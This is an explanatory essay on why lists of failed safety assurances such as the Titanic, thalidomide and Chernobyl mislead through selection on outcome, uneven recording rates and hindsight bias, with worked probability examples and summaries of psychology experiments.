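# Failed safety assurances as evidence: selection, hindsight and false alarms

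## What does a list of failed safety assurances claim to show?

A safety assurance is a statement, made before anyone knows the outcome, that a technology will not cause a named harm or is very unlikely to. Engineers, companies and governments make such statements about ships, drugs, reactors and crops. An assurance fails when the harm it ruled out happens, or when far more of that harm happens than it allowed for. People who distrust a new assurance often reply by listing old ones that failed.

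Three entries are especially familiar. Green (2001), in *Key Lessons from the History of Science and Technology*, recounts that people widely described the *Titanic* as unsinkable before its maiden voyage in 1912. It sank on that voyage, and fifteen hundred people died. The medical history *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* reports that advertisements for thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also gave to pregnant women for morning sickness, called it completely safe until its ban in November 1961. *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany* puts the number of children born with malformations at 10,000 or more. According to Time's *Deadly Meltdown*, Vitali Sklyarov, the power minister of Soviet Ukraine, put the odds of a meltdown at "one in 10,000 years" in an English-language magazine in February 1986. A reactor at Chernobyl exploded that April.

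Green compiled a list of this kind for New Zealand's Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment, who wanted the country to learn from older technologies before it settled its policy on genetic modification. Green writes that the public remembers what scientists in the military, agribusiness and the drug industry said about the safety of fallout, pesticides and thalidomide, so it is increasingly sceptical when scientists from biotechnology companies vouch for their own products. The implied argument is that confident assurances have often failed, so a new one deserves less trust than its confidence would suggest.

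A single case, such as the *Titanic*, is enough to show that confident assurances sometimes fail and that confidence does not guarantee safety. The claim that they often fail is about the proportion that fail, so supporting it requires knowing how many confident assurances were made in total. Adding more disasters to the list does not supply that total.

Lists can also show how assurances go wrong, as in Green's account of leaded petrol. The US Surgeon General wrote to the president of General Motors with his concerns in 1922, yet for some forty years after a cautionary committee report of 1926, General Motors, Standard Oil, duPont and the lead industry's trade associations paid for all the research into the additive's effects on health. Green concludes that governments should regulate industry independently and not rely on its own scientific assurances. One well-documented case can reveal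 a mechanism like this, but finding out whether industry-funded assurances fail more often than others would also require data on the industry-funded assurances that held.

### Four kinds of case

Comparing assurances with alarms makes the missing total easier to see. An alarm is a public warning that a technology causes or will cause a named harm. Some technologies attract assurances and others attract alarms, and the harm may or may not turn out to be real, which gives a table with four cells.

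| | The harm was real | The harm was not there |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gave an assurance | Failed assurance | Correct assurance |
| Someone raised an alarm | Correct alarm | False alarm |

Green's report is about technology's unpleasant surprises, but it contains an example for every cell. Thalidomide is a failed assurance. In 1974 three American research teams published findings that CFCs, then used in spray cans and refrigerators, could deplete the ozone layer. This was a correct alarm, as the later discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole showed. During the 1960s people worried that water vapour from a large fleet of supersonic airliners would alter the climate. Green says this fear proved unfounded, so it counts as a false alarm. In 1972 NASA stated that exhaust from the space shuttle's solid-fuel rockets posed no significant environmental risk. This assurance was correct. Research that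 NASA later commissioned linked chlorine, which the rockets release, to ozone loss, but did not find that the shuttle flights themselves had a significant effect.

It was also rather lucky. According to a history of the ozone debate that Green quotes, the space scientists had not realised that chlorine destroys ozone efficiently. The table sorts statements by outcome, not by the quality of the reasoning behind them, so a careless assurance can be listed as correct and a careful one as a failure.

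People tend to confuse the share of assurances that fail with the share of alarms that are false. The first is the number of failed assurances divided by all assurances, and the second is the number of false alarms divided by all alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that over some period officials and companies gave 1,000 assurances, of which 20 failed, while critics raised 50 alarms, of which 30 were false. Then 2% of assurances failed and 60% of alarms were false. A sceptic's list of the 20 failures and an optimist's list of the 30 false alarms could both be accurate, but neither list is enough to calculate either percentage. If only 20 assurances had been correct instead of 980, the sceptic's list would be the same, but the failure rate would be 50%.

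Histories of disasters can also mislead by making assurances seem to fail more often than they do. Of the 40 technologies that did harm in the invented example, 20 had been assured safe and critics had rightly warned about the other 20. Half of the disasters therefore followed an assurance, and anyone who reads accident inquiries will keep coming across such cases. But someone deciding whether to believe a new assurance needs to know what share of assurances failed, which was 2%.

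Real cases fit the cells less neatly. Asbestosis, the lung disease that asbestos fibres cause, usually takes 25 to 40 years to appear, according to Green, so an assurance that looks correct after a decade may still fail. This helps the sceptic, because any count of correct assurances will include some that have yet to fail. Other statements are never tested. In 1971, witnesses told a congressional hearing that exhaust from a planned fleet of 800 American supersonic airliners could thin the ozone layer and raise rates of skin cancer, but the fleet was never built.

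A single technology can also appear in more than one cell, because assurances and alarms concern particular harms. The American drug regulator did not approve thalidomide, and *Thalidomide-Revisited* attributes this to reports of nerve damage in adults, a different harm from the birth defects that made the drug notorious. At Chernobyl, officials made opposite statements about the same harm. Two state inspectors, Yevgeny Simonov and Yuri Laushkin, cited the station in 1983 for a dangerous type of reactor and predicted a serious accident sooner or later, according to Russian Life's *Chernobyl* (2016). An official citation may not strictly be a public warning, but it shows that the minister's 1986 estimate was one of several opinions inside the Soviet system. A fair count has to consider each statement and each harm separately. Counting technologies would require choosing between the promoters'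 assurances about thalidomide and the regulator's decision not to approve it.

### Reference classes and base rates

The sceptic's argument needs a reference class and a base rate. A reference class is the set of past cases that someone compares with a new case to estimate how likely an outcome is. The base rate is the share of those past cases that had that outcome.

Suppose a plumber mends a tap and promises that it will not leak again. If 6 of the 200 taps the plumber has mended leaked within a year, the base rate of failure is 3%, which is a sensible starting estimate for this tap unless something is special about it. If the householder instead only asks neighbours for complaints about the plumber, six people may come forward with true, convincing stories, some with photographs of the damage. The householder then learns that the promise can fail, and perhaps something about how, but not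 whether the failure rate is 3% or 60%.

The example also shows why the choice of reference class matters. If the tap sits on very old pipework, and 4 of the plumber's 20 repairs on old pipework leaked, then 20% is probably a better guide than 3%. The choice is much harder with a new technology, because people disagree about which past cases resemble it. Green's list includes ocean liners, pesticides, dams and imported possums, and it isn't obvious which of these genetic modification most resembles. Green argues that biological systems produce delayed and unpredictable effects that built objects mostly do not, and that invasive species are a strong parallel to modified organisms that spread in the wild. This is in effect an argument for a narrower reference class, and the case for caution depends more on that argument than on the length of the list.

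### How the record gets distorted

Whether a long list of failed assurances shows a high failure rate depends on how the cases came to be recorded, and three separate things can distort the record.

Failures get written down and successes do not. A shipwreck leaves a date, a death toll, an inquiry and often new regulations on record, but nobody goes back after a safe crossing to note that the builder's assurance was correct. People who compile lists then select further. Abraham, in *Top Twenty Technological Screw-ups of the 20th Century*, a light-hearted list that includes both the *Titanic* and Chernobyl, admits that "several hundred thousand worthy achievements were left out". The satirists Cerf and Navasky joked about this kind of selection in 2008, writing that critics had attacked their book *The Experts Speak* because it "failed to find a single expert who was right". They conceded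 that in theory the experts might have been right as much as half the time. The publisher's description promises a couple of thousand expert errors. Cerf and Navasky were looking for errors, so the book's lack of correct predictions is not evidence of how often experts are right.

This is selection on the outcome, which means choosing cases because of how they ended. Cases chosen this way cannot show how common that ending is. Serious compilers do it too. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) is the second volume of a study of hazards that governments acted on late. It took its topics on the advice of its editor, an editorial team and an advisory board. It acknowledges that most of the cases in the two volumes are "false negatives", where early warnings existed and nobody took preventive action. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers,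 new research shows* reports that, for the first volume, the agency looked for cases where precautions had later proved unnecessary but found none strong enough to include. Such cases may be rare, or they may leave fewer records, and the search alone cannot show which explanation is right.

How much selection misleads depends on the recording rate, which is the probability that a case of a given kind gets noticed and enters the list. It depends especially on how much that rate differs between failures and successes. The rate also differs among failures. Green borrows the term "signal event" from risk analysts for an accident like the *Titanic* that shocks people into reform, and remarks that the car never had one, although it killed more people every year, because each crash was a small personal disaster. Slow or scattered harms are easy to leave off a list, and in this respect the record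 understates the harm technology does.

Hindsight bias also distorts the cases that do get in. Once people know how a story ended, they tend to think the outcome was more foreseeable than it was, and they read earlier statements in that light. Green says only that people widely described the *Titanic* as unsinkable, while Abraham says its manufacturers did, which makes a much better entry. Fukushima, the Japanese nuclear plant that a tsunami wrecked in 2011, raises the same doubt. Yukiya Amano, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, blamed in part a widespread assumption in Japan that its plants were so safe that an accident of this size was "simply unthinkable". He was describing, after the accident, what people had assumed before it. Listing Fukushima as a failed assurance would require a statement that somebody actually made.

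Sklyarov's figure was printed before the explosion. The interview survives in *Peace and Plenty in Pripyat*, on the website Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, and includes his explanation that three independent safety lines protected the reactor controls. He did not specify whether the odds were for one reactor or for all of them. If they were for one, a country with 50 reactors should expect a meltdown about every 200 years. An explosion within about two months would count heavily against either reading, but *Time*, writing afterwards, described the minister as "boasting", and it is now hard to read the number as an estimate. The European agency apparently saw this danger of hindsight, since edie reports that it asked contributors to its first volume to judge their cases by the spirit of the times.

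Outcomes can move a case from one cell to another. Abraham ends his list of failures with the Year 2000 computer bug, but according to edie, the European agency considered the same bug a possible example of unnecessary precaution.

The last distortion works in the other direction, because some harms would leave nobody to record them. An assurance that a technology will not wipe out humanity, for example, can only ever be recorded as correct so far. The same problem appears on a smaller scale in an ancient story. Someone shows Diagoras of Melos paintings of sailors who escaped shipwreck and asks whether they prove that the gods look after people. He answers that far more sailors drowned, and they have no paintings there.

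That is survivorship bias, the error of treating the cases that passed some filter as if they were all the cases. In most textbook examples the filter removes failures. Investment funds that do badly close or merge into others, so the average record of the funds still open overstates how well the industry has done. Lists of failed assurances leave out the successes instead. The *Titanic* sank and became one of the most famous ships in the world, while few people can name the liners that crossed safely for decades and were then scrapped. Readers who distrust success stories because the failures are missing should worry that these lists are missing successes. The exception is any failure that would have left no one to make the list, since it would be missing too.

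## How far can a list made only of disasters mislead?

A list can consist mostly of failures even when almost every assurance holds. The gap between the share of failures on the list and the true share depends on two recording rates, r1 for failed assurances and r0 for correct ones.

Suppose that people give N assurances and that a fraction f of them fail. Then f·N assurances fail, and the list picks up f·N·r1 of them. The other (1 − f)·N hold, and the list picks up (1 − f)·N·r0. Dividing the failures in the list by all its entries cancels N and leaves

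share of failures in the list = f·r1 / (f·r1 + (1 − f)·r0)

When r1 and r0 are equal, they cancel too, and the share is f. Otherwise the list over-represents whichever kind of case is easier to record.

Suppose 1% of 100,000 assurances fail, and a list includes 90% of the failures (r1 = 0.9) but only 0.1% of the correct assurances (r0 = 0.001). The list then contains 900 of the 1,000 failures and 99 of the 99,000 correct assurances. Failures make up 90% of its 999 entries, although the true failure rate is 1%.

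Someone who thinks that one in ten correct assurances gets recorded (r0 = 0.1) would estimate a much higher failure rate from the same list. The 900 failures still stand for 1,000, but the 99 correct assurances now stand for 990 instead of 99,000. That makes 1,000 failures out of 1,990, or about 50%. The list alone can't settle whether the rate is 1% or 50%, because its entries are the same in both cases. The table shows the failure rates this list implies for different values of r0, with r1 fixed at 0.9.

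| If the recording rate of correct assurances (r0) is | the 99 correct ones in the list stand for | and the true failure rate is about |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 110 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 990 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 9,900 | 9% |
| 0.001 | 99,000 | 1% |
| 0.0001 | 990,000 | 0.1% |

The formula is shorter when written in odds. The odds of failure in the list are the true odds multiplied by r1/r0. In the example, the true odds are 1 to 99 and r1/r0 is 900, so the odds in the list are about 9 to 1. Making the list longer does not change these odds. If a compiler doubles the effort and finds 1,800 failures and 198 successes, the odds are still about 9 to 1.

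The value of r1 could be too high. Big disasters may get recorded nine times in ten, but most failures are probably small, such as a solvent that gave some workers headaches. If only one failure in a hundred enters the list, the 900 failures on it represent 90,000, and with r0 still at 0.001 the failure rate is about 48%. Unrecorded failures therefore matter as much as unrecorded successes, and anyone who thinks the list exaggerates the failure rate has to argue that successes are much less likely to be recorded than failures.

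A list made only of disasters is the extreme case. Here r0 is zero, so the formula gives 100% for any failure rate above zero. Someone who could estimate the two recording rates could work out the actual failure rate from a mixed list, but not from this one.

### How uneven is the record?

Estimating r0 for safety assurances would require a register of the ones that held, which few fields keep. Deaths are easier to study because governments count them all, while newspapers report only some. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) compared the two counts for 41 causes of death in the United States. They tallied every death reported in the daily paper of Eugene, Oregon, over 184 days in alternate months of 1975.

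The newspaper never mentioned 19 of the 41 causes of death, including diabetes, which killed about 39,000 Americans a year. Tornadoes killed about 90 a year, and the newspaper reported 36 tornado deaths, which the researchers thought might be every one in the country on the dates they studied. Homicide appeared 9.6 times as often as suicide, although suicide killed more people. The newspaper reported 715 deaths from accidents and 111 from disease. If deaths fell evenly over the year, that is roughly one accidental death in 80 and one death from disease in 8,000, so an accidental death was about 99 times as likely to be reported.

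If failed assurances were 99 times as likely to be listed as correct ones, a true failure rate of 1% would produce a list that was half failures. The real ratio may well be larger, because a death from heart disease is at least an event, with a date and a name, while a reactor running normally is not. Lichtenstein and colleagues remark that the media do not report successful plane trips or reactor operations. But the ratio of 99 comes from one local paper's coverage of deaths in one year, so it only suggests what the ratio for assurances might be.

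The evidence on whether uneven coverage also distorts people's beliefs has shifted. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had proposed in 1973 that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut they called the availability heuristic. Lichtenstein and colleagues asked students to estimate yearly deaths from each cause. Those who were given the approximate number of car-accident deaths as a guide estimated 688 deaths from tornadoes (the true figure was 90), 2,138 from diabetes (38,950) and 25,900 from heart disease (738,000). The researchers concluded that people overestimate deaths from sensational causes and underestimate deaths from undramatic ones, partly because of the news, and textbooks have repeated this since.

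Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reexamined the original American data and searched for replications. Of the 816 articles he found, only two had collected both media coverage and people's estimates for the same set of causes of death, one in Germany and one in Switzerland. Dramatic deaths got more than their share of coverage in all three countries, although the German evidence was weak when Pachur sorted causes into dramatic and undramatic, and strong only when he used ratings of how dramatic each one was. People tended to overestimate dramatic deaths only in the American data. Taken together, the three sets of data were about seven times as likely if there was no such tendency as if there was. The number of deaths of each kind that people could recall among their own acquaintances did predict their estimates.

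So the newspapers' bias is well supported, but the idea that readers simply absorb it is not. This is less reassuring for lists of assurances, because readers can't use the experience of people they know to correct the published record. Most people know somebody with diabetes, but hardly anyone knows someone who certified a food colouring as harmless and turned out to be right.

Being warned about the problem may not help much either. In a last experiment, Lichtenstein and colleagues showed students estimates that earlier students had got badly wrong and asked for better ones. Half of them also got an explanation, with examples, of how publicity and memorable cases distort such judgements. On average, 53.8% of the answers from students given the explanation improved on the earlier estimates, compared with 52.4% for the other students. To correct for a bias, people need to know how large it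 is as well as that it exists.

### Selecting on the outcome

Leaving out successful assurances also makes it hard to learn why assurances fail. Suppose every disaster on a list followed a confident statement by an expert with a financial interest. The list alone cannot show that the financial interest explains the failures. As the political scientist Barbara Geddes (1990) explained in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, studying only cases that ended the same way can show what they have in common, but we also need to know whether cases that ended differently lack that feature.

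Geddes's main example is economic growth. Scholars trying to explain fast growth in developing countries had usually studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. Governments in all five had kept tight control over trade unions, and many scholars concluded that repressing labour helps growth. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 for labour repression, using the US State Department's human rights reports, and compared the scores with growth in income per head from 1960 to 1982. The relationship disappeared in this wider group. The slope was slightly negative, and repression accounted for about 7% of the variation in growth.

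Geddes showed that the evidence people had offered for the theory did not support it, because the same five countries would have looked no different if the theory were false. She notes that a comparison of two variables cannot rule out that repression matters once other causes are taken into account.

A compiler can make this mistake without looking at outcomes. When Geddes restricted her comparison to East Asia, repression appeared to account for 56% of the variation in growth. She had chosen the countries by region, but East Asian countries grew unusually fast in that period, so this came close to choosing them by result. Similarly, a list of every assurance given about asbestos, lead and tobacco, including the successes, would still be skewed, because those industries are famous for how their products turned out. Its failure rate would be accurate for those three industries but a poor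 guide to any other.

Geddes's treatment of revolutions is a closer parallel, because revolutions, like disasters, are rare and dramatic. Theda Skocpol had argued in a 1979 book, from the cases of France, Russia and China, that foreign military threats set off the crises that lead to revolution. Geddes looked at Latin American countries that had the social conditions Skocpol thought necessary, and counted a country as threatened only if it had lost a war and had also been invaded or lost territory. She found seven such defeats with no revolution in the following twenty years, and one, Bolivia's in 1935, that did precede a revolution. Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979 had revolutions with no recent defeat. Geddes calls this a cursory check and notes that her countries were not a random sample either. Still, three revolutions that each followed a foreign threat looked like a pattern until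 someone asked how often such threats were not followed by revolution. In the same way, we need to know how often experts spoke with equal confidence and no disaster followed.

One reply is that a historian may only want to understand the *Titanic*, not ships in general. *Insights and Pitfalls*, a later article on selection bias in case studies, argues that researchers have reason to worry about this bias even when they do not care whether their findings generalise. That seems right for claims about causes. Saying that the builders' confidence caused even this one sinking implies something about what would have happened with less confident builders, which we cannot learn from the sinking alone.

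Leaving out failures can also mislead. The behavioural scientist Jerker Denrell argued in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003) that survivorship bias affects what people learn about management. They mostly see companies that still exist, and books and the business press concentrate on the most successful of those. Practices that often ruin companies can therefore look like good ones.

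Suppose there are 100 bold companies and 100 cautious ones. Half of the bold ones earn 20% a year and the other half collapse, while all of the cautious ones earn 5%. A researcher who studies only the companies still trading will find 50 bold ones, all far ahead of their cautious rivals, and may well recommend boldness. In the formula, r1 is now tiny and r0 is large. If half of all bold strategies fail but the record holds only 1% of the failures (r1) and 90% of the successes (r0), failures make up about 1% of the record.

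Denrell's case matters here because some failed assurances disappear from the record, as failed companies do, while the sinking of an ocean liner does not. A manufacturer can quietly withdraw a product that was making people ill, and a harm that takes thirty years to appear may never be traced back to the promise. In such fields, the record makes the people who gave assurances look more reliable than they were. Deciding which way a given record is biased therefore requires an argument about how it came about. Denrell also concedes, as Stanford Graduate School of Business (2004) reports, that even with the missing cases included, noisy data and luck would make it hard to identify what causes success.

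### Two collections and the weight of a chosen example

*The Experts Speak*, by Cerf and Navasky, collects expert errors from every field, so only some of them concern safety. The Pessimists Archive is a similar collection of fears. It reprints old newspaper warnings online about technologies that now seem harmless, such as the bicycle and the Walkman. A 1920s warning about leaded petrol would not belong there, because it was right.

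Each collection is persuasive by itself, but someone who took both as typical would have to believe that assurances of safety always fail and that warnings of harm are always mistaken. That is impossible when an assurance and a warning concern the same harm, since one of them has to be right. Every entry in both collections can be accurate only because each collection omits the kind of case found in the other, along with many unremarkable cases.

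The same reasoning applies to a single example that somebody brings to an argument. Suppose a householder thinks it equally likely that 3% or 60% of repairs fail for the plumber who promises that a mended tap will not leak. She picks one of the plumber's 200 past customers at random, and that customer's tap leaked. A leak is 20 times as likely if the rate is 60%, so she should now be about 95% confident in the higher figure.

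Suppose instead that a rival plumber gives her the name of the same customer, whose tap did leak. The rival was looking for such a customer and could ask all 200. If the failure rate is 60%, he is certain to find one. If it is 3%, he still has a 99.8% chance. His success is almost equally likely either way, so her confidence should stay at about 50%.

The right weight for the example lies between these extremes and depends on how many places the searcher could look. If the rival knew only 5 customers, finding a leak among them should raise her confidence to about 87%. If he knew 20, it should rise to about 69%. So when someone cites a striking failed assurance, it helps to ask how many assurances they could have searched through. The whole history of technology contains an enormous number, so a determined searcher would find shocking failures whether assurances were usually reliable or usually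 worthless.

The search also matters because a searcher with many cases to choose from will bring the worst. The *Titanic* is unusual even among shipwrecks. A weak example can therefore be informative. If someone with every reason to find a damning case, and plenty of records to search, offers only a minor one, it is fair to suspect that there was nothing worse to find. Finding no case at all is even more informative. If the rival had asked all 200 customers and found no leak, the householder could have dropped the 60% figure and begun to doubt the 3%, since at that rate the rival would find no leak only about once in 440 such searches.

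### What a biased list can establish

A list made only of disasters can still refute a claim that a certain kind of failure cannot happen. One genuine case is enough, whatever the motives of the person who went looking for it, because the claim was about every case.

Cases chosen for their outcomes are also a good way to learn how failures come about. Geddes herself calls such studies ideal for working out how something happened and suggesting possible causes, provided the researcher then tests those causes on other cases. In the history of leaded petrol, the industry paid for nearly all the research on its own product. That history gives anyone who hears a new assurance a reason to check who paid for the studies behind it, even if nobody knows how often the answer matters.

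A list also gives a minimum count. If it contains 20 genuine failures, at least 20 assurances failed. If we also know the maximum number of assurances given, we can calculate a minimum failure rate. For example, if only 500 plants of a certain type exist and each got one assurance, 20 failures mean a failure rate of at least 4%, whatever the two recording rates are. Among at most 10,000 assurances, the same 20 failures would mean a rate of at least one in 500, which is enough to refute a promise that no more than one in 10,000 goes wrong.

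The sceptic therefore does better with a short list from a small, well-defined class than with a long one from the whole history of technology, and better still with a full count of that class. The minimum also depends on the entries being sound. If five of the 20 rest only on what people said after the accident, as an entry for Fukushima might, the minimum drops from 4% to 3%.

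## Does knowing the outcome change what people think was promised?

An entry on a list of failed assurances can only be as reliable as the statement it records, and the person who copies out that statement already knows the outcome. Psychologists have studied how this knowledge affects judgement since the 1970s, and the main effect is hindsight bias.

Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, reviewed a literature of more than 800 papers and divided the bias into three parts. Memory distortion is misremembering an earlier judgment, as when a woman who gave a local dam a 5% chance of failing recalls, after it fails, that she said 20%. Inevitability is the belief that the dam had to fail, and foreseeability is her belief that she could have seen the failure coming. Roese and Vohs think each part builds on the one before, but they call the evidence for how the parts fit together sparse.

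All three make the engineer who vouched for the dam look worse than he did at the time. But some of what people gain in hindsight is knowledge, and Roese and Vohs distinguish it from bias by how people use it. A doctor who sees a tumour on a new X-ray should use it to treat the patient, but she can't fairly use it to condemn a colleague who had only an earlier X-ray that looked clear to the naked eye.

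Outcome bias is a different mistake. It leads people to assume that whoever caused an accident was careless, according to the law article *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability*. The psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in 1988. They described decisions such as a surgeon's choice to operate with a known chance of success, and people rated the same decision lower when the patient died. Their first experiment had only 20 participants, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated it with 692 in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* and again found that outcomes changed the ratings.

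Suppose an inspector says that a bridge has a 1 in 1,000 chance of collapsing within ten years, and it collapses. Someone with hindsight bias decides that the danger must have been much greater and that the inspector should have seen it. Someone with outcome bias accepts the 1 in 1,000 figure but still thinks less of the inspector for giving it. But if his estimates are right and he inspects 1,000 such bridges, he should expect about one to collapse within ten years, and that one will appear on the list of failed assurances.

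### How large is the effect?

The classic experiments come from a 1975 paper by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). He gave students in Israel a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as a British war against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and four ways it might have ended. Some students read only the account. Others also read a last sentence that presented one of the four endings as the true one, whether or not it was. All the students then estimated how probable each ending had been, given the account.

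In one group of students, those who read no ending put the probability of a British victory at 33.8%, while those who read that the British had won put it at 57.2%. Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind across four events. In every one, students who had read an ending rated it as more likely than students who had not, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

The ending also changed how relevant students found the details of the account, which Fischhoff asked them to rate on a seven-point scale. The detail that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses averaged 5.78 among students who read of a British victory and 4.11 among those who read of a Gurkha victory. Something similar could easily happen with an old assurance, so that a qualification readers would have skipped before the Titanic sank looks like an evasion afterward.

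Fischhoff then told other students to answer as if they did not know the ending. Their estimates still rose by 9.2 points, not significantly less than without that instruction. When he asked students to guess how people who did not know the ending had answered, the rise was 8.7 points. This last task is very close to what a compiler does when deciding whether earlier experts should have known better.

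Ruth Beyth and Fischhoff also tested real memories. Just before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their answers. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events that had not.

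*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.39, where d is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers vary. If answers follow a bell curve, about 65% of people who know an outcome rate it as more likely than the average person who doesn't know it does.

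Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, part of an online record of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment in 2021 with 890 people and found a larger effect than the average, d = 0.60. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil, after preregistering their methods and planned analysis before collecting the data. They found no significant difference between people who knew the ending and those who did not, and all their comparisons combined gave a small effect, d = 0.12. FORRT also lists a failed replication by Pinto (2024). Pinto, like Seda and colleagues, added measures of depression and described the main result in nearly the same words, so the two reports may cover the same participants.

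The average effect across many studies is modest, though it seems to vary considerably with the people and the material. A shift of ten percentage points can make a one-in-three chance look closer to an even one, but it is not enough to make a careful assurance look absurd. A sceptic can therefore fairly reply that hindsight bias does not explain the worst entries on the list.

### A flood, before and after

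Courts face the same problem as compilers of lists, because to decide whether someone was negligent they have to ask whether that person's view of a risk was reasonable before the accident. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how well 76 Stanford University students could do this.

The students listened to a half-hour recording, with slides, about a new drawbridge in Duluth. The river usually froze in winter, so the city did not need anyone to raise the bridge for ships, but ice or debris could still lodge under it and flood the banks. A winter operator would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood about $1 million. The students had to apply a rule from the American judge Learned Hand, under which a precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the harm multiplied by its probability. By this rule, the city should hire the operator if the chance of a flood in any year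 was above 10%.

Witnesses gave everyone the same evidence. The river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years but had never risen as high as the bridge. A dock inspector had seen no boats break loose in ten winters, while a retired inspector claimed to remember four or five cases in 40 years.

One group heard this evidence as a planning committee deciding whether to hire the operator. A second group heard it as a trial in which the city had not hired anyone, a barge had lodged under the bridge, and the flood had damaged a bakery, whose owner was suing. The judge told them to use only the information available when the city made its decision. A third group heard the same trial with an extra warning from the judge about hindsight and instructions to think of ways events could have gone differently.

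| What the students heard | Share who thought the city should hire, or should have hired, the operator |
|---|---|
| A hearing before any flood | 24% (6 of 25) |
| A trial after the flood | 57.7% (15 of 26) |
| A trial after the flood, with a warning about hindsight | 56% (14 of 25) |

The city's decision amounted to an assurance that a flood was too unlikely to be worth guarding against. Three-quarters of the students agreed with it before the flood, and most thought it negligent afterwards. The warning made almost no difference. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that in the experiments where thinking about other outcomes did reduce the bias, people had to write down why those outcomes might have happened.

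The experiment was small, and a trial encourages people to assign blame more than a planning meeting does. The students' probability estimates also clustered on either side of the 10% line, so some of them may have decided about the operator first and chosen a number to fit.

Kamin and Rachlinski admit that people might underestimate harms that have not happened yet, in which case the students at the hearing could have been too complacent. The experiment shows that the two groups disagreed about the same evidence, but not which group was right. It implies that readers of old assurances would probably have been less harsh at the time, but it can't establish that they are too harsh now.

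### Remembering too much confidence

Two months before the Chernobyl accident, Verplanken and Pieters (1988), in *Individual differences in reverse Hindsight bias*, asked 212 people how likely it was that nuclear power would cause many casualties in the Netherlands. Five months after the accident, they asked the same people for similar estimates in hindsight. Hindsight bias would lead people to remember having been more worried than they were, but the participants gave lower probabilities than they had originally.

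Verplanken and Pieters call this reverse hindsight bias, and the title of their paper includes the phrase "I never thought something like chernobyl would happen". People who scored high on a measure of how inclined they are to think things through did not show the effect, and their two sets of answers matched more often. Verplanken and Pieters think these people remembered their earlier answers better.

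Some of the reverse effect could instead be the usual hindsight effect. People in the Nixon study remembered giving lower probabilities than they actually had to things that did not happen, and this question was about casualties in the Netherlands, where no such accident had happened.

Either way, people who remember being calmer than they really were may also remember officials being more reassuring than the officials really were. This is an inference from Verplanken and Pieters's result, because they asked people about their own estimates, not about what officials had told them. It would fit Amano's "simply unthinkable" remark about Fukushima, which he made when earlier doubts were easy to forget.

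The usual and reverse effects don't always cancel out, because both can make the same assurance look worse. If people think the accident was foreseeable, the official looks negligent for not seeing it. If they also remember his tone as more confident than it was, he looks arrogant too. Someone compiling failed assurances can avoid the second mistake by checking the official's exact words.

### Three familiar entries

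Checking what was promised is hard because most accounts of a disaster come from people who already knew it had happened. Meuer, Nestler and Oeberst (2022), in *What Determines Hindsight Bias in Written Work*, note that hindsight bias appears in written work such as Wikipedia articles as well as in individual judgement. A compiler who relies on later histories can therefore copy their writers' bias.

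In *The Myth of the Titanic* (1999), the cultural historian Richard Howells argued that the famous claim that the ship was unsinkable largely arose after it sank. On his account, few people thought of the *Titanic* as uniquely unsinkable before its voyage, and the story spread because it made the disaster seem like a punishment for pride.

Some people did come close to calling the *Titanic* unsinkable before it sank. In a 1910 brochure, its owner, the White Star Line, claimed that the ship and its sister ship, the *Olympic*, were "designed to be unsinkable", but only "as far as it is possible to do so". In 1911, a writer in the trade journal *The Shipbuilder* explained that the captain could close the watertight doors with an electric switch and make the vessel "practically unsinkable". The best-known unqualified statement came from Philip Franklin, the head of the parent company's New York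 office. He told reporters on 15 April 1912 that he believed the ship was unsinkable, not knowing that it had already sunk.

The *Titanic* should therefore stay on the list, because "practically unsinkable" is a claim that sinking was very unlikely. But the entry should quote the owner's qualified claim of 1910 and not suggest that the public or the builders had said the ship could not sink. Franklin's remark is weak evidence of what anyone promised the passengers, because he made it after they had boarded.

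Another favourite example comes from the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus. In September 1933 he told a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Twelve years later, the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan. People usually say that the greatest expert in the field had dismissed nuclear energy as impossible.

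According to the report in *The Times* the next day, Rutherford had been talking about breaking up atoms by firing protons at them, which he called a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy. He was right, because most of the protons miss and the machine uses far more energy than it releases. The bombs and reactors that came later used neutrons in a chain reaction that depended on nuclear fission, which nobody discovered until the end of 1938. In a 2011 article on what Rutherford really meant, the historian of physics John Jenkin also noted that Rutherford had privately told Maurice Hankey, a senior British official responsible for defence planning, that work on the nucleus might one day matter to the country's defence and that the government should keep an eye on it.

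Rutherford's remark may still count as a poor forecast, because listeners would probably have taken it to cover more than proton beams. But it doesn't belong on a list of failed safety assurances, because he was talking about whether something would work, not whether it would do harm, and his private advice was closer to an alarm.

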